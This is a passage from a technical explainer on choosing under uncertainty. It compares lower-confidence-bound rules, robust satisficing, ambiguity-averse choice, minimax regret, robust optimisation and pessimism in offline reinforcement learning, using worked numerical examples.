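The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule is a special case. Suppose each true value may lie anywhere within k standard errors of its estimate, independently of the others, and the decision maker does not rule out any distribution over those ranges. The worst distribution for an option puts all probability at the bottom of its range, so the option's minimum expected value is V − ks, its LCB. For the earlier options A (estimate 10, standard error 1) and B (estimate 12, standard error 6), the bounds are 10 − k and 12 − 6k.

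If she can divide her money between A and B, the shape of the set matters too. With independent ranges, every error can be as bad as possible at once, so no mixture has a better worst case than the better of the two options. In lecture slides from 2024, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, Ben-Haim considers a set shaped like an ellipse, which excludes cases where all the errors are extreme together. With k = 1, putting about 8% of the money into B then raises the worst case from 9 to about 9.12.

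### What the axioms leave open

The axioms govern how a person's choices fit together, but they don't determine which distributions belong in the set. The set may contain every possible distribution, or it may contain only one, which makes the rule ordinary expected utility. Someone who uses k = 0.25 will choose B and someone who uses k = 1 will choose A, and both satisfy every axiom. Analysts can use data to choose the set, but the assumptions they need don't come from the axioms.

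The axioms also do not remove an optimistic bias. If both estimates are 3 too high and k = 1, A's true value lies between 6 and 8, entirely below its supposed worst case of 9.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two standards of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that she is wrong. According to a later version, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, the objective standard requires an option to do at least as well as its rival under every probability distribution being considered, while the subjective standard requires only that its minimum across those distributions be at least as high as the rival's.

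For A and B, the result depends on how wide the ranges are:

| k | Objectively rational choice | Subjectively rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.29 | B | B |
| Between 0.29 and 0.4 | Neither | B |
| Above 0.4 | Neither | A |

Choosing A never meets the objective standard, because A has the lower estimated value and B could always turn out to be better. A cautious person can defend choosing A, but she can't prove to someone who prefers B that he is mistaken.

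### Meeting a requirement

Ben-Haim asks how large an error an option can tolerate while still meeting a requirement, q, such as the income a firm needs to repay a loan. His method, robust satisficing, picks the option that tolerates the largest error. If errors are measured in standard errors, the worst value of an option with an error of size h is V − hs. Setting this equal to q gives the option's robustness:

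h = (V − q) / s

If q is greater than V, the robustness is zero. The LCB rule chooses the option with the highest guaranteed value for a given size of error, whereas robust satisficing chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve a given value.

| Requirement q | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Choice | Chance that A meets q | Chance that B meets q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
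| 6 | 4.00 | 1.00 | A | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | A | 84% | 69% |
| 9.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Either | 66% | 66% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 | B | 50% | 63% |
| 11 | 0 | 0.17 | B | 16% | 57% |

A firm that needs 9 should choose A, but one that needs 11 should choose B, because A would reach 11 only if its estimate were too low. A high target can therefore make the more uncertain option the better choice, even for someone who wants to be as safe as possible.

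The last two columns assume that each true value is normally distributed around its estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. Under this assumption, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim shows that the same holds for any shape of distribution, as long as all the options share it, each estimate is the mean of its distribution, and the spreads are proportional to the standard errors. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape or how large the spreads are.

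The conditions are stricter than they look. If the analyst overlooked a source of error, A's real spread might be 4. A would then have a 60% chance of reaching 9, compared with 69% for B, but its calculated robustness would still be higher.

The condition about averages also assumes that the problem shrinkage is meant to solve is absent. If comparable options average 8, with a standard deviation of 4, then the best forecasts are 9.88 for A and 9.23 for B, and the remaining uncertainty is smaller for both. A then has a 45% chance of reaching 10 and B has 41%, but robust satisficing picks B. With these figures, it picks the option less likely to succeed whenever the requirement is between 9.6 and about 10.15.

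Ben-Haim presents the method as a response to the optimizer's curse, since a decision maker who needs only q isn't relying on the full estimate. But the chosen option's robustness also tends to be overestimated. If ten options have the same standard error, the most robust is the one with the highest estimate. If all ten are truly worth exactly q, none has any margin for error, yet the chosen option will appear to tolerate an error of 1.54 standard errors on average.

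Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has long argued that robust satisficing is the old worst-case rule in another form, and that it covers only errors near an estimate that may itself be badly wrong. The example of A and B supports the first point, because any requirement below 9.6 leads to the same choice as any k above 0.4. Ben-Haim replies that an analyst using a worst-case rule must specify how bad things could get, while one using robust satisficing need only specify what is good enough. This is an advantage for a firm that knows the size of its loan but not how wrong its estimates could be.

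It doesn't fully meet the second point. Suppose the market for A might not exist, which would make A worthless. Knowing that A can tolerate an error of one standard error then helps little, because the possible error is ten standard errors. The method could in principle consider an error of that size, but the ranking of A and B at q = 9 doesn't depend on how likely that error is.

### Avoiding information and honouring sunk costs

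In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only when a person makes a single decision. When decisions come in stages, they say, the same attitude leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd.

Their example of aversion to information uses the urn with 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones. A player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. She also bets on black or red, and wins $10 if she is right. She can bet before the draw, or wait at no charge until someone tells her whether the ball is yellow and bet only if it isn't.

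1. If she bets before the draw, choosing red means that she wins on red or yellow. This has a known chance of 2/3 and is worth $6.67. Choosing black could have a chance as low as 1/3 and is worth $3.33, so she bets on red.
2. If she waits and learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Black is now worth $3.33 and red is worth nothing, so she bets on black.
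3. Before the draw, she foresees this switch. She values the plan that ends with a bet on black at $3.33, so she prefers not to wait.

She would even pay up to $3.33 to avoid the information. Someone with a single probability for each colour would never do this, because she could always ignore what she learned.

In the sunk-cost example, yellow now pays nothing unless the player invests beforehand, which raises its prize to $10. If the investment costs $3, her best plan is to invest and then bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, which is worth $3.67. If it costs $5, her best plan is to keep her money and bet on black, which is worth $3.33. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she has the same information and faces the same bet for $10 in both cases. If she keeps to her plan, she bets on red only because she has already spent $3 that she can't get back.

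Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the examples come from two different ways of dealing with a well-known conflict. A theory that permits every kind of ambiguity aversion can't also require people both to ignore the past and to carry out their original plans. The player who avoids information ignores the past but knows she will abandon her plan, while the player who honours sunk costs keeps to her plan by letting the past influence her. Epstein and Schneider's approach, the most popular in applications, reduces the conflict by allowing only some kinds of ambiguity aversion.

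Siniscalchi defends the player who avoids information. In his view, she avoids it because she would lose the ability to commit to red if she waited, not because she dislikes information. If she could bind herself to bet on red, she would be equally happy to wait. He compares her to a smoker who throws away his cigarettes because he expects to smoke them if he keeps them.

He also changes the game so that information is useful. The player can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red" before the draw, or she can wait and choose between these bets after learning whether the ball is yellow. A binding plan to bet on red unless the ball is yellow is worth $6.67, while the best bet without information is worth $3.33. If she can't bind herself, she will bet on "black or yellow" whatever she learns, so waiting is also worth only $3.33, and the lack of commitment cancels the entire value of the information.

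Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with smoking. They argued that a craving is a physical constraint, whereas a person can change how she thinks about uncertainty once she sees the consequences. Siniscalchi answers that if she keeps the same preferences after thinking it over, calling them irrational only expresses the critic's own taste. He doesn't find the sunk-cost example especially compelling, but he shares Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about letting the past influence a decision. His own objection is that a person who did so might learn the same thing in two different problems and perceive different ambiguity in each.

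His reply shows that the player is consistent, but consistency does little to help someone who wants to avoid overestimating her options. More information would reduce the errors that cause the optimizer's curse, so a rule that sometimes leads her to refuse information has a real drawback.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend ambiguity aversion by arguing that rational beliefs need some justification as well as consistency. They ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, two terms that mean nothing to the reader. Savage's axioms require an answer, but any probability would satisfy them. The axioms also allow someone to be certain that smoking is harmless and to stay certain whatever the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that when the evidence doesn't justify any particular probability, it is more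 rational to admit this than to invent one.

They don't claim that the worst-case rule is perfectly rational either. It violates the sure-thing principle, which they find compelling, and they think no choice is perfectly rational in some situations. The main alternative is to keep to a default, such as common medical practice or peace instead of war, unless there is good reason to depart from it, but this can favour the status quo for no good reason. Their defence is also limited because the bounds of a set of probabilities can be as arbitrary as a single probability. Someone who can't justify giving an event a 62.4% chance may be no better able to justify a range from 50% to 70%.

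### Minimax regret

One of Gilboa and colleagues' examples is a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a new vaccine. It would prevent deaths from a virus but might cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose the plausible ranges, in deaths per million babies, are independent of each other:

| | Fewest deaths | Most deaths | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
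| No vaccine | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Vaccine | 0 | 55 | 35 |

The worst-case rule rejects the vaccine because 55 deaths are worse than 50. But rejecting it could lead to 50 more deaths than accepting it, if the vaccine would have prevented every death, while accepting it could lead to at most 35 more deaths than rejecting it. Savage suggested minimax regret, a rule that compares these differences, called regrets, and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the vaccine. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts the gains that a cautious choice might miss.

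Minimax regret often applies no caution to uncertain estimates. Suppose A is estimated at 10 with a standard error of 1, B is estimated at 12 with a standard error of 6, and each true value can lie within k standard errors of its estimate. Choosing A carries a regret of up to 2 + 7k, because B might be worth 12 + 6k while A is worth only 10 − k. Choosing B carries a regret of up to 7k − 2, or none if this is negative. B therefore has the smaller maximum regret for every k. With two options and ranges like these, minimax regret always selects the higher estimate, so it leaves the expected disappointment unchanged.

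With more options, the rule may favour the precise one. Suppose k = 1 and someone adds option D, which has the same estimate and standard error as B but an independent error. The largest possible regret from choosing A is still 9, but for B it rises from 5 to 12, because D might be worth 18 while B is worth 6. The rule therefore switches from B to A, which is strange because D looks no better than B and nothing about A or B has changed.

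## How do robust optimisation and planning set the size of the margin?

Someone who chooses by the worst plausible case still has to decide which cases are plausible. When choosing between A and B, she can try several values of k and see where the choice changes. A firm that plans thousands of deliveries or investments has too many unknown quantities to do this, and it chooses amounts rather than options from a short list. Specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of planning, have therefore looked for ways to calculate how wide the set of plausible cases should be.

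### Plans fitted to a sample

Suppose a bus company sets the scheduled time for a route and judges a schedule by its squared error, which is the square of the gap in minutes between the scheduled and actual times. Travel times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The best schedule is the true average time, which has an average squared error of 100. The company has records of only ten trips, and it schedules their average because that time has the lowest average squared error on those records.

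With n records and a variance of σ², the two costs are on average

cost on the records = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

true cost of the chosen schedule = σ² × (1 + 1/n)

The company therefore expects a cost of 90 and gets 110. Half of the gap is regret, since the best schedule costs 100. The other half arises because the average of the ten records fits those records better than the true average does. If the company fitted five quantities, such as separate effects for weather and time of day, instead of one, it would expect a cost of 50 and get 150 on new trips in the same conditions.

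This is the optimizer's curse with infinitely many options, since the company picks the schedule with the lowest estimated cost.

### A budget of uncertainty

In robust optimisation, the planner specifies an uncertainty set of values that the unknown quantities might take, and picks the plan that does best under the least favourable values in the set. In the simplest version, each quantity has its own range, and all of them can take their worst values at once. If a lorry carries 100 parcels listed at 25 kg each, and each could be up to 2.5 kg heavier or lighter, the planner has to leave 250 kg of capacity spare, based on the listed weights.

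*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) proposed a version that needs a smaller margin. The planner sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and requires the plan to work if any Γ of the quantities take their worst values while the rest keep their listed values. If the errors are independent and symmetrical, the chance of failure is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where n is the number of uncertain quantities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Limiting this chance to 1% requires a budget of about 24 for 100 quantities and 105 for 2,000. The lorry then needs only about 61 kg of spare capacity.

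In one example, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items, whose weights could each be wrong by up to 10%. Protecting against all the worst weights at once reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. A budget of about 37, which protects against that many weights being at their worst at once, reduced it by only 1.5%, with at most a 0.6% chance of exceeding the weight limit.

The saving depends on errors cancelling out, and they won't if the planner picks parcels for their low listed weights. If the 100 chosen parcels are on average 1 kg heavier than listed, the load will be 100 kg heavier than expected, which is more than the 61 kg in reserve. As with the pumping station, she should correct the estimates before adding a margin.

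### Worst cases near the observed distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from the observed distribution, which gives every past observation equal weight. The uncertainty set contains all the probability distributions within some distance of it. The planner then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, picking the plan with the highest worst-case average across the set.

Suppose a firm has records for 100 days, half good and half bad. A steady plan would have earned 60 on each good day and 40 on each bad one, and a volatile plan would have earned 94 and 10. The steady plan averages 50 and the volatile plan 52. If the firm allows for up to 60% of days being bad, the worst-case averages are 48 and 43.6, so it picks the steady plan.

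One common measure of distance is the root mean square of the relative changes in the weights. If this can be at most c, and no weight becomes negative, then

worst-case average = sample average − c × standard deviation

Here c is 0.2, because going from 50% to 60% is a relative change of 20%. Setting c = k/√n deducts k standard errors from every plan's average, so the method becomes the LCB rule. In this example, k is 2. With 10,000 days of records, the same k makes c 0.02. The worst-case averages are then 49.8 and 51.2, and the firm picks the volatile plan.

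Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version without a fixed limit, in which distributions further from the data carry a larger penalty. A parameter δ controls how far the worst case can move from the data. With the distance suitably scaled, the worst-case value for small δ is approximately

sample average − (δ/2) × variance

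With a δ of 0.01, the steady plan scores 49.5 and the volatile one 43.2, whether the firm has 100 days of records or a million. A fixed δ therefore acts like risk aversion. It may protect the firm if conditions change, but to correct for sampling error, δ would have to shrink as the firm collected more data.

### What the caution costs

A little of this caution usually lowers the average outcome only slightly. Suppose a firm that invests an amount x has an expected profit of 100 − (x − 10)², with a variance of 40x. Investing 10 gives the highest expected profit. Investing 9 lowers the expected profit by 1% and the variance by 10%, while investing 5 lowers them by 25% and 50%. The first small cut in investment has little effect on expected profit because the profit curve is almost flat near its peak. Gotoh and colleagues show that this holds generally when returns diminish. For small δ, the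 shift in the plan lowers the average in proportion to δ² and the variance in proportion to δ.

They tested this on a portfolio of ten assets, using 50 months of returns. A moderate δ cut the estimated variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. In a statistical model fitted to 569 breast cancer records, caution improved the average fit by 1.1% and reduced the variance by 33%. But such improvements in the average are small and unreliable. No amount of caution raised the portfolio's expected utility, although 50 months is very little data for ten assets.

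Optimism sometimes gives a better average. In *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) simulated a shop that buys stock at 9, sells it at 10 and gets nothing for unsold stock. Sample average approximation (SAA) chooses the plan with the best average on the sample. With 30 past observations of demand, the SAA order earned 189 on average and no cautious order did better, but an optimistic rule that gave favourable demand extra weight earned 193. The 193 figure must include some simulation error, because the stated prices and demand allow an average of at most about 191.

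The percentile formula explains why optimism helps here. Unsold stock costs nine times as much as a missed sale, so the best order is the 10th percentile of demand. Low demand is rare and widely scattered in this example, so 30 observations give an unstable estimate of that percentile, and the shop sometimes orders far too little. The optimistic rule raises the order towards levels of demand that are observed more often, so the order varies less from sample to sample.

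The optimistic order was also more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution, and the right adjustment was hard to find. When the researchers estimated it by resampling the data, their estimates were in the right direction for 88% of the samples with 30 observations, but for only 49% of those with 15, which is no better than chance. The gain from the best adjustment, whether cautious or optimistic, is roughly proportional to 1/n², so doubling the number of observations cuts the gain to about a quarter.

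In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Esfahani and Kuhn proved that distributionally robust optimisation is optimal by a criterion that concerns the forecast. A planner is disappointed if the true expected cost of her plan exceeds the predicted cost. They consider only methods for which the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rn) as the number of observations, n, grows. Among these, the method that predicts the lowest cost takes the worst case over all distributions within a distance r of the observed one. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

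The result doesn't conflict with the shop example, because a method with a more pessimistic forecast, or one that fails the criterion, may still find a plan with a lower true cost. The criterion is also strict. With an r of 0.05, the chance of disappointment falls from roughly 0.7% for 100 observations to less than one in a billion billion for 1,000. A planner who would accept a 1% chance at every sample size can use a set that shrinks as the data accumulate.

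### How large should the set be?

Many planners use a set that contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. These levels gave very conservative plans in Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio example. One reason is that such a set allows for errors in every direction. Suppose we have independent, equally precise estimates of the average returns of ten assets. A 95% confidence region for all ten extends 4.3 standard errors in every direction, but a 95% lower bound on the average return of a single portfolio, fixed in advance, is only 1.6 standard errors below its estimate.

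A portfolio chosen for its high estimate may need a margin of more than 1.6 standard errors, depending on how much the assets differ. If all ten assets truly earned nothing, and the planner could buy or sell them in any proportions with the same overall standard error, the best-looking mixture would appear to earn 3.1 standard errors on average, twice as much as the best-looking of ten equal options. If one mixture is clearly the best, the overestimate is much smaller.

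Planners can instead try sets of several sizes on held-back or resampled data and keep the size with the highest average. In the portfolio example this led to no caution, because the average doesn't reflect the fall in variance. Gotoh and colleagues recommend estimating both the average and the variance for each size and choosing a balance between them. Planners can also set a target and use the largest set for which the plan still meets it, which is similar to Ben-Haim's robust satisficing.

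Held-back data may also contain too few disasters. Sadana (2025), in *What's hidden in the tails?*, a talk on joint work with Erick Delage and Angelos Georghiou, considers planners who measure risk by

(1/α) × log(average of e^(α × loss))

This measure gives large losses extra weight, especially when α is high. Suppose an insurer has a 1% chance of losing 100, and α is 0.05. The true risk is then about 18, but 61% of samples of 50 contain no loss, so their estimated risk is zero. In simulations of insurance pricing, ordinary validation on held-back data led to smaller sets than methods that first corrected this bias, and Sadana reports that the larger sets were better.

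### Correcting only the forecast

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) keeps the planner's decision rule and corrects the estimate of how well the plan will do. The criterion (OIC) estimates how closely the plan has been fitted to each observation and removes the resulting bias from the forecast. It generalises the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models with different numbers of fitted parameters.

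For the bus company, the correction adds 2/n of the cost on the records. The main alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data, computes a plan from the rest and tests it on the part set aside. The table shows the average forecast from each method:

| Method | Forecast with 10 trips | Forecast with 100 trips | Extra plans to compute for 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
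| Cost on the records | 90.0 | 99.00 | 0 |
| OIC | 108.0 | 100.98 | 0 |
| Cross-validation, one trip set aside at a time | 111.1 | 101.01 | 100 |
| Cross-validation, a fifth set aside at a time | 112.5 | 101.25 | 5 |
| True cost | 110.0 | 101.00 | |

Setting aside a fifth of the data makes the forecast slightly too pessimistic, because it describes schedules based on only 80% of the trips. Setting aside one trip at a time is more accurate, but requires a new optimisation for every trip, which is slow for a large plan. OIC is nearly as accurate with 100 trips and needs no further optimisation, although the planner has to know how the plan responds to small changes in the data.

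Like a bootstrap correction, OIC doesn't reduce regret by itself, but a planner can also use it to choose the size of an uncertainty set. The uncorrected cost on the sample can't be used for this, because it is always lowest with no caution at all. In an example with 40 assets and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues found that OIC identified the set with the lowest true cost. Like cross-validation, OIC corrects only for sampling error. If all the recorded trips took place during school holidays, neither method would account for slower traffic during term time.

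### Plans with many steps

Some plans are a series of decisions, each of which affects what can happen next. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each state after each action. The planner works backwards from the last step. In each state, it finds the action with the highest expected total of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. If the transition probabilities are estimates, errors in them affect every earlier step.

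Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a cautious version of this method, and journals published their full papers in 2005. The planner replaces each estimated distribution with a set P(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and picks the best action under the least favourable distribution:

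Vₜ(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of the expected value under p of [r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)] }

Here Vₜ(s) is the worst-case value of being in state s at step t, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. The sets can be confidence regions based on past transitions. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each probability its own interval can make the plan very conservative.

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process and collect a reward. Plans designed for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary plan under the estimated probabilities, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. These figures don't show which plan was better under the true probabilities, which Iyengar also generated but used only to produce the data.

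The robust equation assumes that the worst case at one step doesn't limit the worst case at another, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose a plan succeeds only if all ten of its steps succeed. Each step has an estimated 0.95 chance of success, with a standard error of 0.025, and the planner allows two standard errors either way, from 0.90 to 1.00. The central estimate for the whole plan is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The robust equation uses 0.90 at every step and gives 0.35.

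If the ten errors are independent, this bound is too cautious for the same reason as the regulators' stacked margins. Each chance has a relative standard error of about 2.6%, so their product has one of about √10 × 2.6%, or 8.3%. Going down two of these standard errors, on a logarithmic scale, gives a joint bound of about 0.51. The difference grows with the number of steps:

| Steps | Central estimate | Step-by-step worst case | Joint bound with independent errors |
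|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If every step depends on the same unknown probability, such as the reliability of one machine, 0.35 is the right bound for ten steps, because a machine that works only 90% of the time has that same chance of working at every step.

The choice of bound can change which plan is chosen. If the planner could instead take a single step with a known 45% chance of success, it would take that step under the step-by-step worst case but keep the ten-step plan under the joint bound. If the estimates are free of selection bias, the ten-step plan's expected chance of success is about 0.60 with independent errors and 0.62 with a shared one, so someone who only wants the best average result should choose the ten-step plan in both cases.

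Iyengar uses a version of Ellsberg's urn to show how rectangularity can fail. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. After a ball is drawn, the planner first learns whether it is green and later learns its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. But suppose the planner works out the worst case for a bet on red step by step. At the first step, the worst case is an urn with no blue balls, where the chance that the ball isn't green is 1/3. At the second, it is an urn with no green balls, where the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a 1/9 chance of red, which no single urn could produce.

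Whether the assumption is reasonable can depend on the time between visits. Iyengar suggests that delays on a road may well change before a driver returns to the same junction, so a new worst case on each visit makes sense there. It may not make sense on a data network, where traffic returns much sooner. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that fixed probabilities are easier to estimate but make the robust problem much harder to solve. They therefore estimated the sets as if the probabilities were fixed, then planned as if they could change at every step, which gives a safe but possibly too cautious bound. When a plan has no end date and later rewards count for less, fixed and changing probabilities give the same worst-case value, although the calculation still treats different states separately.

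The joint bound can be too optimistic if the planner chose the steps for their high estimates. Suppose that at each of ten steps she picks the action with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones. Each action has a true chance of success of 0.90, estimated with a standard error of 0.025. The highest estimate averages 0.90 + 1.54 × 0.025, or about 0.94, so she expects the whole plan to succeed about 53% of the time, but the true figure is 35%. The errors at different steps are independent, but selection makes most of them favourable, so they don't cancel out. A joint bound two standard errors below her estimate would be about 45%, which is still too high. Deducting 1.54 standard errors at every step removes the bias.

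## Is the lower-confidence-bound rule best when the data are fixed?

The planner who chose among ten equally good actions at each step had equally precise estimates of all of them. Records of past decisions usually give more precise estimates for some actions than for others. A hospital may have given one drug to 10,000 patients and another to five, because doctors mostly prescribe what they already believe works. Suppose it now has to choose one drug using only those records. Machine-learning researchers call this offline or batch learning, and many recommend pessimism, which in the simplest case means the LCB rule.

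### A lucky option with one record

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* how picking the option with the highest average can fail. One option always pays 1/2. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1/4. If the records contain a single trial of one of these poorer options and it paid 1, that option's average is 1, which is higher than the best option's 1/2. With ten of the poorer options and one trial of each, the chance that at least one paid 1 is 94%.

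More records of the best option don't help, because its average is already exact. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any number of records from 500 up, there are problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which at least 91% of the records are of the best option and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 on average.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 records. Another 999 options each give that reward with probability 0.01 and have one record each. The chance that none of the 999 gave a reward in its single trial is about 1 in 23,000, so the highest-average rule almost always picks an option with an expected reward of 0.01.

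The LCB rule avoids this by deducting more from options with fewer records. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues deduct

√(log(2m/δ) / (2n))

where m is the number of options, n is the number of records for the option in question, and δ is a small allowance for error. With 1,000 options and a δ of 1%, the deduction is about 0.025 for the option with 10,000 records and 2.47 for an option with one. The lower bounds are then about 0.97 and, at best, −1.47, so the rule picks the right option.

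This deduction is a multiple of the largest standard error that an option with n records could have. Calculating the standard error from each option's own records would be dangerous, because an option that returned 1 in both of its trials would show no variation and so have a deduction of zero.

### The guarantee

Let b be an option's deduction, and suppose that every option's true value lies within its own b of its estimate. The regret of the LCB rule is then at most twice the b of the best option:

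1. The chosen option's true value is at least its lower bound.
2. Its lower bound is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, because the rule chose it.
3. The best option's estimate is at most b below its true value. Its lower bound is another b below the estimate, so it is at most 2b below the true value.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) write that they couldn't find an earlier paper that states this result, although they believe researchers already knew it informally. Similar reasoning gives guarantees for two other rules. The optimistic rule picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), the estimate plus b.

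| Rule | Largest possible regret | Guarantee in the 1,000-option example |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | 2 × b of the best option | 0.05 |
| Highest average | b of the best option + b of the chosen option | 2.5 |
| UCB | 2 × b of the chosen option | 4.9 |

The last two guarantees are useless in this example, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Those rules could select any of the 1,000 options, so a useful guarantee for them requires good data on every option, while one for the LCB rule requires good data only on the best option.

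Nobody knows beforehand which option is best. For the earlier options A (estimate 10, standard error 1) and B (estimate 12, standard error 6), suppose b is one standard error. The LCB rule picks A, and its regret is guaranteed to be at most 2 if A is better and at most 12 if B is better. The guarantee is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think that the best option, or one nearly as good, was well sampled. If a well-sampled option has a b of 0.02 and is worth 0.03 less than the best, the regret is at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.07, even if the best option has no records.

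The guarantee also fails if b understates the error. For example, if doctors gave the common drug mainly to healthier patients, its average will be too high. With 10,000 records, the deduction will be tiny, but the bias will remain.

Buckman and colleagues use a more general version of this argument to explain why overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Regret can be large if a rule greatly overestimates even one option, whereas underestimates matter only if they affect every good option. Pessimism accepts larger underestimates in exchange for smaller overestimates. If a rule deducts only a fraction α of b, its regret is at most

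(1 + α) × b of the best option + (1 − α) × the largest b

If the two b's are 0.1 and 1, this limit is 1.1 with no deduction, 0.65 with half the deduction and 0.2 with the full deduction. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Their formula doesn't explain this, because the limit it gives never rises as α increases. But the limit describes the worst case, so a smaller deduction may still do better in typical problems.

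### How much of the data must concern the best option?

Coverage is how well the records sample the options that matter, and Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by the best option's share of the records. With ten options, 10,000 records and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives these limits, each of which holds with at least 90% probability:

| Best option's share of the records | Regret of the LCB rule is at most |
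|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.49 |

Four times as many records would halve each limit. When the best option may have half of the records or fewer, no rule can guarantee much better than this.

If the best option has more than half of the records, the simpler rule of picking the most common option and ignoring the payoffs has a better guarantee. With a share of two thirds and 100 records, this rule errs at most 0.3% of the time, and its chance of error falls exponentially as records accumulate. The LCB rule turns into this one if its deduction is large enough, but it then fails when the most common option is bad. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the deduction is optimal in both situations. Copying the majority also requires trust in whoever made the past decisions, since you can't tell from the option counts whether those people chose well.

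This weakness of the LCB rule disappears when the decision depends on circumstances, as when a doctor treats several kinds of patient. The records may then contain no case of the best treatment for some kinds of patient, so even copying an expert leads to some errors. With two or more kinds of patient, the LCB rule is close to optimal at every level of coverage.

Pessimism matters more for sequences of decisions, because there are so many possible plans. On a grid of 64 squares with four moves from each, there are 4⁶⁴ fixed plans, or about 3 × 10³⁸. No set of records could sample more than a tiny fraction of them well. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) analysed a pessimistic rule for such problems in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* According to Xiao and colleagues, Jin, Yang and Wang showed that the rule is optimal in the worst case if each problem is weighted by the uncertainty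 involved in its best plan.

Buckman and colleagues tested several rules on a grid of this size, using 2,000 recorded moves from players who ranged from random to expert. The ordinary rule, which takes the records at face value, did well with varied records and badly with an expert's. Copying the recorded player worked well only if that player was good. The pessimistic rule did well with both varied records and an expert's.

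The results were similar in four simple video games with 500,000 recorded moves. But in one, Freeway, the pessimistic rule barely improved on copying the recorded player, while the ordinary rule came close to the best possible score with moderately varied records. Buckman and colleagues had no practical way to calculate a neural network's uncertainty, so in these games they penalised any departure from that player's behaviour. That penalty doesn't shrink as records accumulate, so the rule may never find the best plan.

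### Cautious, neutral and optimistic rules

A guarantee for the LCB rule doesn't show that other rules are worse. Xiao and colleagues compared a whole family of rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average + α/√n

where n is the option's number of records. A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the highest-average rule and a positive α gives the UCB rule. For any fixed set of record counts, they proved that all these rules are nearly optimal in the worst case, provided that α isn't too large in either direction. The worst-case regret of each is roughly proportional to 1/√n for the option with the fewest records, and no rule can do much better.

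Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.5. The other is truly worth either 1 or 0, and has a single record with a standard error of 1. The cautious rule subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, and the optimistic rule adds two.

| Rule | Average regret if the uncertain option is worth 1 | Average regret if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.467 | 0.003 |
| Highest average | 0.154 | 0.154 |
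| UCB | 0.003 | 0.467 |

The LCB rule nearly always picks the known option and the UCB rule nearly always picks the uncertain one, so each does badly in one of the two cases. Their worst regret is about three times that of the highest-average rule. Xiao and colleagues' standard ignores constant factors like this one, so all three rules count as nearly optimal.

Xiao and colleagues then asked whether any rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. Such rules exist when the learner can keep testing options, but not when the data are fixed. In the table, the highest-average rule has about 50 times the regret of whichever rule is biased in the right direction for the problem. They proved that for any rule there are problems where this ratio grows without limit as the records accumulate.

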